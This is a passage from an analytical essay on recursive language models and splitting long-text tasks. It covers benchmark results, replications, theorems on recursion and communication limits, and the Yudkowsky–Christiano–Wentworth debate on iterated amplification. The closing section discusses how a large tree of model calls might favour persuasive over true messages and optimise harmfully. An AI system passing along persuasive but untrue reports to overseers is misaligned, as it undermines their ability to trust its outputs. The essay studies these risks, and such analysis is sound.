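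A root can also lose an answer that its calls have already found. In the run with 131 users, the code had stored the finished list of pairs in a variable. Qwen3-Coder then checked the list, started over, and repeated the whole process five times. It finally wrote out a wrong answer itself instead of returning the variable. This is an unusual kind of merging loss because the merge itself had succeeded.

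Depth one cost an average of 43 cents per OOLONG task, compared with 14 cents for a single pass. Across the four sets of tasks, the median RLM run with GPT-5 was cheaper than the median single-pass run, but some very expensive runs, in which the root had trouble finding an answer, raised the mean.

### Two attempts to repeat the results

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested RLMs with two other models, using 20 samples per condition. The OOLONG lists were 1,000 to 65,000 tokens long, at most half the length in the original test.

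| Model and test | Single pass | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, finding one hidden fact | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one hidden fact | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |

Kimi K2's drop of nearly 27 points on OOLONG is large even for such a small sample. The differences between depth one and depth two on OOLONG amount to one or two answers out of 20, so they are weak evidence about the effect of deeper recursion. Recursion more clearly increased running time. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the hidden fact in a single pass, 89 at depth one and 345 at depth two.

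According to Wang, DeepSeek scored zero on OOLONG even though it had found the answers, because it wrote long explanations instead of the required form and the scoring program rejected them. Part of the rise to 42.1 therefore reflects better formatting. Formatting also hurt Kimi K2's score as an RLM, since it often returned the Python command for printing an answer instead of the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found such errors when they collected Qwen3-Coder's runs to train a smaller model, where 16% of the turns misused the marker for a final answer. A root model trained for this environment would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so some of Kimi K2's loss may have little to do with splitting the text.

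The other study came from Apple in the same month. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran the GPT-5 tests with and without model calls.

| Test | Original, code only | Original, depth 1 | Apple, code only | Apple, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Research questions | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
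| OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |

In Apple's runs, recursion lowered GPT-5's scores on two of the three tests and added only 2.5 points on OOLONG, where the original study had found a gain of 20. The two studies' depth-one scores on OOLONG are similar, but their code-only scores differ widely. A good deal of the original gain may therefore come from a code-only baseline that was low by chance. With Qwen3-Coder, recursion raised scores on all three tests in Apple's runs, by 0.8 to 6.6 points.

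### Choosing among several programs

Alizadeh and colleagues argued that the choice of program matters more than whether the program calls a model. Their own system, SRLM, has the root attempt each task eight times. It keeps the attempts that gave the most common answer, then picks the one with the best combination of stated confidence and short reasoning. For an attempt with T steps, where the model rates its confidence at step t as v_t out of 100, the score is

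score = (Σ_t log(v_t/100)) × (total tokens written)

The sum is never positive, so the best attempt is the one whose score is closest to zero. Under the rule as the paper states it, this last step can change the answer only when two answers tie for most common, because otherwise all the remaining attempts agree.

With GPT-5 and no model calls, SRLM scored 74.1 on code questions, 94.6 on research questions and 60.7 on OOLONG, all higher than the scores of a single recursive run. Its eight attempts run in parallel, so they take about as long as one but use far more computation. The comparison therefore shows that recursion isn't the only good way to use extra computation, but it doesn't show that recursion would do worse with the same amount. Adding model calls to SRLM lowered its scores on code and research questions but raised its OOLONG score to 65.5. That fits the tasks, since only OOLONG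 needs a separate judgement about almost every line.

Alizadeh and colleagues also extended the original tests to all six domains of LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 4 million tokens. Averaged over the two models, recursion was more effective on code repositories and structured data than on documents and dialogue histories. Code and structured data come in well-marked parts that a program can go through in order, while documents and dialogue histories require a reader to connect evidence spread over the whole text. On texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, RLMs often scored lower than the same model reading the whole text at once.

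The two findings may overlap, because the code repositories in LongBench-v2 tend to be much longer than the dialogue histories, so length may explain part of the difference between domains. The study also counts OOLONG among search-oriented tasks, which is misleading because almost every line matters. OOLONG resembles code repositories in that a program can find the boundaries between the parts. In a long conversation, however, a remark may refer to something said hours earlier, and nothing in the formatting marks the connection.

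### When people supply the split

The same study gives some evidence that choosing a program is hard, and an experiment in the original paper tests this more directly. LongCoT-mini is a set of problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess, each with many interdependent steps. The problems are difficult because of the long chain of reasoning, not the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on them, both by itself and as an RLM, with and without hints about how to break up the problems.

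The hints instruct the root to have one call list the subproblems and their dependencies, without solving any. The root then sends out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, includes the earlier answers it needs, checks each result and moves on to the next layer. The hints forbid the root from doing any of the mathematics itself.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
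|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone on mathematics and computer science. The hints raised its score by 26 points in mathematics and 35 in computer science. The model, the environment and the problems were the same, so the RLM could carry out a good decomposition but often didn't find one. Some of the gain may have come from the instruction to check each answer, which isn't part of choosing a decomposition.

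Similar hints lowered GPT-5.2's overall score when it worked without the environment, so a good plan was not enough by itself. The hints did help in mathematics, where GPT-5.2 alone scored 37.0 with them, which was higher than the RLM's score with hints.

These problems may also be easier to split than most, because the hints instruct the planning call to copy each subproblem word for word. That works when the subproblems are already written in the prompt, but a novel doesn't contain a list of the questions one would need to answer to identify its theme.

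Examples had a similar effect on OOLONG. Adding records of earlier RLM runs to the root model's instructions improved both its first attempt at splitting the task and its final score, even when the records came from an unrelated task. RLMs often recovered from a bad first attempt, but the first attempt still affected the result.

### Training the root

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, two of whom also worked on RLMs, argue that splitting should let a model do an unfamiliar task if every call receives a familiar kind of input. A call that labels 50 lines does the same job whether the full list has 1,000 lines or 100,000. The root's code can also stay the same, since a loop over a list works at any length.

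One study trained a small Qwen model only on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. When the model worked as a recursive language model (RLM), its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores in training. When the same model was trained to read the whole text at once, it often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

Training on short tasks carried over poorly to harder tasks that had to be split differently. It raised a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from an average of 46.1 to 48.5 on eight other benchmarks. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark and work out a program that could solve them. Opus then built artificial tasks with different content that the same program would solve. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B the program as a hint for these tasks, then trained it on its successful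 runs. The table shows four of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average length in tokens | Single pass | RLM | RLM after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongReason | 118,000 | 69.1 | 85.3 | 90.1 |
| OOLONG-real | 175,000 | 20.7 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| CTC-Bench | 32,000–1 million (range) | 7.9 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| ExpertLongBench | 31,000 | 58.2 | 53.1 | 71.2 |
| All eight benchmarks | – | 30.5 | 46.1 | 58.5 |

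OOLONG-real, the harder half of OOLONG, is made from transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, a game in which players make up a story together and roll dice to decide what happens. Questions include how many spells of a certain kind the players cast. The transcripts mix the story with jokes and arguments about rules, and players sometimes revise earlier events. Bertsch and colleagues built OOLONG-real because its inputs can't be split into independent lines. The RLM's lead here, even before training, is therefore better evidence for the method than its results on OOLONG-synth. But the answers are still counts and comparisons, so once calls have identified the spells correctly, a program can count them.

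CTC-Bench has parts called Outlier, Grouping and Contradiction, which seem to require judgements about how entries relate to one another. If so, it is closer to a holistic task than OOLONG-Pairs is. Training doubled the RLM's score on CTC-Bench, but the score remained low.

On ExpertLongBench, which has the shortest texts of the four, the untrained RLM did worse than a single pass. The trained RLM did better than both, but the single-pass model had no comparable training, so the 13-point gap between them doesn't show that splitting is better for such texts. The gains after training also depend on decompositions that a stronger model had worked out in advance for each kind of task. The hints for LongCoT-mini likewise gave the RLM a way to split the task that it hadn't found itself.

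How well an RLM performs also depends on how well the model writes code. With an older and weaker Qwen model, the untrained RLM averaged 15.3 on the eight benchmarks, while single-pass reading averaged 22.6.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether deeper recursion helps when a task is made up of several others. They chained together four tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time separately, and it had to solve each one to receive the next. If success on each were independent, it would complete about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2% because it worked on all four in one growing history. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the figure to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. The copies helped by clearing the history, as the fresh sessions sometimes did in software. Nothing learned in one task was needed in another, so the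 experiment doesn't test whether the copies could share an understanding of a single problem.

### Newer models on OOLONG

Models that read the whole text in one call have improved on OOLONG since the first RLM results. At 128,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues report scores of 62.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 46.4 for GPT-5, both from 2025. Gemini's score is higher than the RLM's 56 to 58 with GPT-5, though the RLM test used only one of the benchmark's datasets.

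Many of the remaining failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the synthetic tasks because its reasoning reached the maximum length first. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 because it attempted only 32% of the tasks, getting 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. A short loop avoids having the model label thousands of lines in a single stretch of reasoning, which is a poor use of a model. Scores like these therefore probably understate how well the models can read.

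*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a smaller model trained to manage its own context. GPT-5.4 did better on short synthetic OOLONG lists, but the two did equally well beyond 40,000 tokens, where reading everything at once becomes less effective.

Systems that split the task have improved as well. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) applies the recursion to whole agent systems. On 199 synthetic OOLONG tasks at 13 different lengths, a model that read the whole list scored 59.2, an RLM 64.4 and a coding agent 71.8. The new system scored 81.4 with GPT-5 and 89.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

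### Judging a novel

None of these tests requires interpreting a novel. Most have answers that are counts, lists of pairs, names or choices among a few options, which a program or a simple comparison can check. A comparable test on the sisters' novel would include questions such as why the woman sold the piano or what the book is about, and people who had read it would judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues say that harder and more natural long-text tasks remain underexplored, and they note in an appendix that splitting an input and querying each part doesn't always work.

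The paper's instructions to the root model include an example using the first Harry Potter novel. The sample code goes through the book section by section and passes each call the notes so far, which is the incremental updating that produced many coherence errors in 2023. Another sample uses a deeper call to identify the key themes of 500 documents. The paper does not test anything similar, so it reports no score for how well this works.

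Unlike the earlier book summarisers, an RLM can return to the text with a better question. After a call reports the sale of the piano, the root could have other calls reread every earlier scene between the sisters to look for a reason for the sale. A second pass like this could have repaired some of the errors in 2021. But the root receives only short reports, and if they describe the sale as ordinary, nothing prompts the root to order the rereading.

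An RLM could also miss relevant scenes if it relied on searching for words. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a code environment for the *Dungeons & Dragons* transcripts, with up to five steps per question. With these tools, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on a single transcript than when it read the transcript whole, and 18 points lower on two transcripts. An RLM can avoid this by running a call on every scene, but the root model must still give those calls the right question.

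## Whether one component must represent the whole problem

The root of an RLM can answer questions about text it never reads, but it still has to choose which queries to run on that text. Critics of decomposition raised a broader form of this concern years before RLMs existed. They doubted that a system could solve a hard problem, or solve it safely, if no part of it understood the whole problem.

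### The objection and the replies

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection to Christiano's iterated amplification. He imagined many people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another without seeing the overall project. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man inside can't use it to order the dinner he wants.

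Yudkowsky couldn't see how any number of workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening would invent Hessian-free optimisation. This is a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday analogy. The workers could invent it by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understood, but then their good intentions would not influence what the program designed. So he accepted that tiny steps can add up to any computation, but doubted whether workers with so little context could find the right one, and whether anyone could trust the result.

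Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought harmful behaviour came from particular optimisation pressures, so the task was to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He also accepted that amplification could do no better than a person with unlimited time to think, but expected even people working in short stretches to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

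The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that ordinary working life already shows that someone needs to understand the whole problem, in an essay he presented as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law usually produce a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer would. He also cited Ought's relay trials, where, by one participant's account, progress came when somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. An engineer who joined the discussion said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings overlap heavily. For example, a problem with a laser may be easiest to fix by changing an algorithm, and a laser specialist who knows nothing about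 the algorithm won't think of that.

Rohin Shah replied that copies of one model differ from employees because somebody can develop a good working method once and give it to every copy. Wei Dai pointed out that in economists' models, organisations are inefficient because their members want different things. He asked why copies that share one aim and cost nothing to hire should have the same problems. Wentworth found Shah's point about shared methods persuasive and wanted people to test it. But he thought that even unselfish groups struggle to work out whose contribution mattered, which is a problem of information.

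The language-model systems built since 2021 support Wentworth on this last point. Their calls have no office politics and often run on the same model, yet they still drop important information that they cannot identify as important. But many of these systems now beat a single reader on tasks that divide well into parts, which is the kind of experimental result Christiano hoped for.

### Four things a component might hold

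The claim that some component must represent the whole problem is hard to assess until one says what the component must hold. There are at least four candidates:

- the whole input, such as the full text of the novel;
- the goal and the plan, meaning what the system is trying to find out and how;
- all the partial results that other calls have produced;
- trained knowledge that every call shares, such as a general grasp of how families quarrel.

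The table applies these to the main designs. The top row is a single-pass reader, for comparison.

| Component | Whole input | Goal and plan | All partial results | Shared trained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass reader | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its own reasoning | Not applicable |
| Final merge step | No | Only if the prompt includes them | Only digests from the level below | Yes, if all calls use one model |
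| Call that updates a running summary | One chunk at a time | Goal only; a program fixes the plan | Only the latest summary | Yes |
| Lead agent | Usually not | Yes | Reports, while they fit | Only if the workers use the same model |
| Root of an RLM | No, but it can open any part | Yes | In variables, mostly outside its window | Only if the calls use the same model |

If shared trained knowledge counts as representing the whole problem, the claim that one component must do so is true of nearly every system here and doesn't help anyone decide how to split a task. This knowledge matters, since a worker needs no instructions to recognise that a missed birthday can hurt. But the workers that summarised novels in 2021 all had it, and their summaries still lacked coherence.

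As the text grows, the reports of partial results fill more of the manager's context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts the limit at W/m reports of m tokens each for a window of W tokens, so a window of 8,000 tokens holds at most 80 reports of 100 tokens. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, suggest merging the reports in a cascade instead, which reduces the load on the manager but leaves no component that receives every report.

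### Long reasoning in short contexts

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case that no single component needs to represent the whole problem. Its recursive model can call itself on a subtask. Each call starts with its own empty context, may make further calls, and returns only its answer. The limited resource is S(n), the longest context that any single call uses on an input of n tokens.

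| Kind of system | Problems it can solve with contexts of length S |
|---|---|
| One growing transcript | Those that take about S steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| Periodic summarising, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need about S units of memory, however long they take |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take up to 2^O(S) steps |

The last row means that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the context. For example, a computer's memory can be modelled as a row of cells, where each cell's next content depends only on a few neighbours. To find what one cell contains after a trillion steps, a call makes further calls to find what the nearby cells contained one step earlier, and those calls do the same for the step before that, back to the start. Each call needs the input, a step number and a position, but never holds the state of the whole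 computation. A step number up to a trillion fits in 40 binary digits, so a context of the input plus some small multiple of 40 tokens is enough, whereas a single transcript would need around a trillion tokens.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a more elaborate controller cannot do fundamentally better with the same context length and depth. By this measure, recursion to a fixed depth has no advantage over summarising. They therefore class Zhang and colleagues' RLM as a shallow system, though the comparison is imperfect because the RLM stores variables.

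These theorems answer part of Yudkowsky's objection by showing that no component has to hold all the partial results. But they rely on the arrangement he described, in which many small workers carry out a program that none of them understands, and they assume that somebody already has the program. They also don't account for the amount of computation required. The chain of calls may be exponentially deep, and calls will repeat each other's work unless the system stores their answers.

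The theorems have little bearing on long documents. Every theorem in the table requires S(n) ≥ n, so each call must have room for at least the entire input, which for a 190,000-token novel means at least 190,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues state that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call must read, and that it helps with a fact hidden in a long text only once the system has some other way to fetch the fact. The proof therefore removes the need for one component to hold all the partial results by letting every call hold the whole input. An RLM can fetch passages, but the theorems don't establish that it will fetch the right ones.

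The same tradeoff appears in one of the accompanying experiments, where the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve logic puzzles. The model tried a value for one variable, called itself on the simplified puzzle, and tried the opposite value if that failed. The researchers put the original puzzle at the top of every call so that each subtask kept access to the overall objective. The model's accuracy was 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, though it had never trained on hard ones. The much larger Qwen3-235B, without this training, scored 88%, 65% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

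In the other experiment, on a tiny version of the board game Go, each call received only the position it had to judge. The longest context was 54 tokens, compared with 16,356 for a model that kept everything in one transcript. On games that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the correct search 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the single-transcript model. Unlike a chapter of a novel, a Go position contains everything a call needs to judge it.

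### When seeing less helps

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a follow-up by Yang, Li and colleagues, tests whether hiding the rest of a problem can help a model learn, apart from saving space. They trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One model saw the full record of the calculation at every step, and the other saw only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. On calculations one and a half to two times as long as the longest in training, the model that saw only the current subproblem scored 99.6%, and the other scored 14.2%.

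The model with the full view had learned shortcuts. In one test, the researchers arranged the training examples so that a value deep in the calculation always equaled the final answer. When they later made the two differ, the full-view model still copied that value 92.7% of the time. The restricted model couldn't see the value, so it had to learn the arithmetic.

This is a reason to doubt that a component always does better with the whole problem in view. But the mathematical guarantee requires that the right answer to a subproblem depend only on the subproblem's own description. "Square 4" meets this condition, but "does this forgotten birthday matter?" does not. The study, whose experiments involve no documents, is therefore relevant to holistic tasks mainly because it identifies the condition they violate.

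### How much the pieces must tell each other

An answer can depend on every part of a text without any component holding the whole text, and with almost no communication between components. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the example of parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, but each worker can report a single bit, even or odd, for its part of the string, and a chain of merges can combine these bits in pairs.

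Other questions have to be answered in several steps. If the facts are scattered among workers, a system looking for the boss of George's friend has to find the friend before it can look for the boss. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a question with k such links needs a number of messages proportional to k in the worst case, and that extra workers don't substantially reduce the number of sequential steps. Li and colleagues' lead agent similarly questioned its workers in rounds.

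Parity is a state-tracking problem, a type in which each worker reports how its part would change the result so far. A worker with digits from the middle can report "keep" or "flip" without knowing the earlier digits. The equivalent report for a middle chapter of the sisters' novel would have to explain what the chapter means after every possible earlier story, which a short report can't do. For example, the forgotten birthday is an insult in one story and a kindness in another, where the sister hates parties.

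Communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to answer a question, makes this kind of limit exact. In its best-known problem, set disjointness, Alice and Bob each have a set drawn from the same n possible elements and must decide whether the sets overlap. Alice could send n bits, one for each element, to show which elements are in her set. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) present the theorem that no method improves on this by more than a constant factor, even if Alice and Bob send messages back and forth and make random choices. *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) states the bound for methods that need to be right only two-thirds of the time.

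If each set has only k elements, a single message needs about k log k bits, according to *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013). Alice can achieve this by sending a short code for each element. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how Håstad and Wigderson used several rounds to reduce the number of bits to an amount proportional to k, and no protocol can do better.

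Suppose one half of a leaked archive lists companies that paid an official, the other half lists companies that won contracts, and the question is whether any company did both. If a worker reads one half and reports on it in 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, the report carries at most about 1,700 bits. When the lists contain tens of thousands of companies, that is too little to answer the question in general, however capable the worker. This limit matters less for a novel. A worker could use 1,700 bits to mark which of 1,700 characters attended a wedding, and most novels have fewer characters than that.

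The novel's difficulty is closer to a problem called Index, where Alice has n yes-or-no facts and Bob wants just one of them. If Alice has to write before Bob names the fact, her message must grow in proportion to n. If Bob can speak first, he needs only about log₂ n bits to name the fact, and Alice can reply with one bit. For a million facts, that is about 20 bits plus the reply. A summary of an early chapter is like Alice's message in the first case, because it is written before the question is known. Rereading the chapter after the sale of the piano has raised the question requires far less communication.

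Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context Compaction Theory* that the connection is exact for agents that replace their history with a summary when the window fills up. For a given error rate, the shortest summary an agent can use is as long as the shortest one-way message Alice can send. The two problems are the same, with Alice as the call that writes the summary and Bob as the later call that has to answer from it.

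They also tested Anthropic's summarising service on a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that the summary would be used only to check whether given items were on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such checks, made far fewer errors. Few people need an agent to memorise 15,000 arbitrary items, so the result is mostly a warning that a working summary can be far from the best possible one.

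### Reading the passages in pairs

These bounds set a minimum on how much information must move between the parts, but they don't require all of it to end up in one place. A system can run one call on every pair of chunks, with the original text of both in the window, so that no component holds more than two chunks. Any two linked passages then appear together in at least one call, and a few lines of code can report whether any call found a link.

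The drawback is the number of calls. A text of 128,000 tokens splits into 16 chunks of 8,000, which form 120 pairs. Using one call per pair means processing 1.92 million tokens, 15 times the length of the text. The joke, the birthday and the piano may lie in three different chunks, and covering every group of three takes 560 calls and 13.4 million tokens. A theme spread over 20 scenes would be impractical to find this way.

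Errors also accumulate across calls. If each of the 120 calls independently has a 2% chance of reporting a false link, the chance of at least one false report is 91%. A further call could check the reported links, but deciding which of them matter to the story again depends on the rest of the book.

Attention in a single-pass reader works similarly at a finer scale, since it can compare each token with all earlier ones. Counting only these comparisons, the 120 calls take slightly less than twice the computation of one pass over the whole text. Unlike separate pairwise calls, the single pass can also build on links it has already found.

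### What long-context progress implies

Models that read everything at once have improved greatly since 2023. This could be evidence that hard problems need a component that represents the whole, but only if these models do better on holistic tasks than systems that split the input, and do so because they integrate information. People who make this argument also have to explain the cases where split systems do better, and they usually say that those systems contain an integrating component anyway.

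Single readers do better in some comparisons, such as those with search on SagaScale and NoCha. But they mostly failed on the masked-character task too, and the direct comparison on new novels is still missing. Poor instructions may also explain a low score for splitting, as the gains from Xu and colleagues' planner suggest. I would still guess that a single reader does better on a novel that fits comfortably in its context window.

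It is harder to establish why a single reader wins. Newer models have had more training of every kind, and training alone can change a score greatly, as it did for the small model in *LongNovel*. A single reader may also win because it has a relevant passage that a search would have missed, which need not involve connecting that passage to anything else. Another possible cause is greater computation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* argues for comparing a group of agents only with the best single agent on the same total budget, and the agent comparisons of 2025 and 2026 showed how much of an apparent advantage can come from using more computation.

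A cleaner test would keep the model, the text and the budget fixed and change only whether information can pass between chapters. Researchers could have a model read a novel under two conditions, one with normal attention and one with attention between chapters blocked until the model starts to write its answer, and train it equally under both. If blocking attention lowered performance on questions about themes but not on questions about single scenes, that would be good evidence that the model needs to integrate information across chapters as it reads to answer questions about themes.

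Most successful split systems contain something that integrates the results, but any system with one output must combine its parts somewhere. An RLM has its root, Li and colleagues' system has its lead agent, and Zhou and colleagues' system has its final call. Even Cursor, which dropped its integrator agent, kept planners and a shared codebase. On OOLONG-Pairs, ordinary code did the combining by pairing up users from a list of labels. If that code counts as representing the whole problem, then so does the addition at the end of a word count, and no result could count against the claim that one component must represent it.

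The claim that one component must represent the whole problem becomes testable once it specifies what the component must hold and on which tasks. One version is that, for interpreting novels, some call must have most of the original text in its window. A system would refute this version if each of its calls could read at most 8,000 tokens and people who knew the books still rated its explanations as highly as those of the same model reading the whole text, at equal cost. A weaker version requires only that some call hold the goal and a running account of the findings. To test it, researchers could remove the goal and the account from the lead agent while keeping the workers and the total budget the same. If quality did not drop on new books, that would refute the weaker version.

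The two sides also predict different trends. If one component must take in the whole, better workers should bring diminishing gains on holistic tasks, while a larger window for the merging call should keep helping. If good questions can replace a large window, better questions from the root should keep closing the gap even if its window stays the same size. Training has already raised RLMs' benchmark scores in this way, though not on any task like interpreting a novel.

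### Integrating information and pursuing goals

Even if the evidence showed that hard tasks need an integrating component, that component would not necessarily pursue goals of its own. A model that has read the sisters' novel may connect the joke, the birthday and the piano correctly and then only write a summary. Pursuing a goal involves choosing actions for their effect on some outcome and finding another way when the first is blocked, which reading comprehension tests don't measure. A lead agent does choose actions to finish its task, but that comes from the loop it runs in and the instructions it receives. Determining whether it would pursue anything beyond the task requires evidence about its behaviour when the task ends or the instructions change.

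A system may push towards an outcome even if none of its components has an overview. Wentworth described how this could happen in a very large tree of calls. Each call passes some messages upwards and drops others, so the messages that reach the top will tend to be the persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every call is honest. Yudkowsky similarly worried that a large enough group of workers could end up searching for whatever wins their approval. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation, and said that amplification would work only if it could improve ability without causing this.
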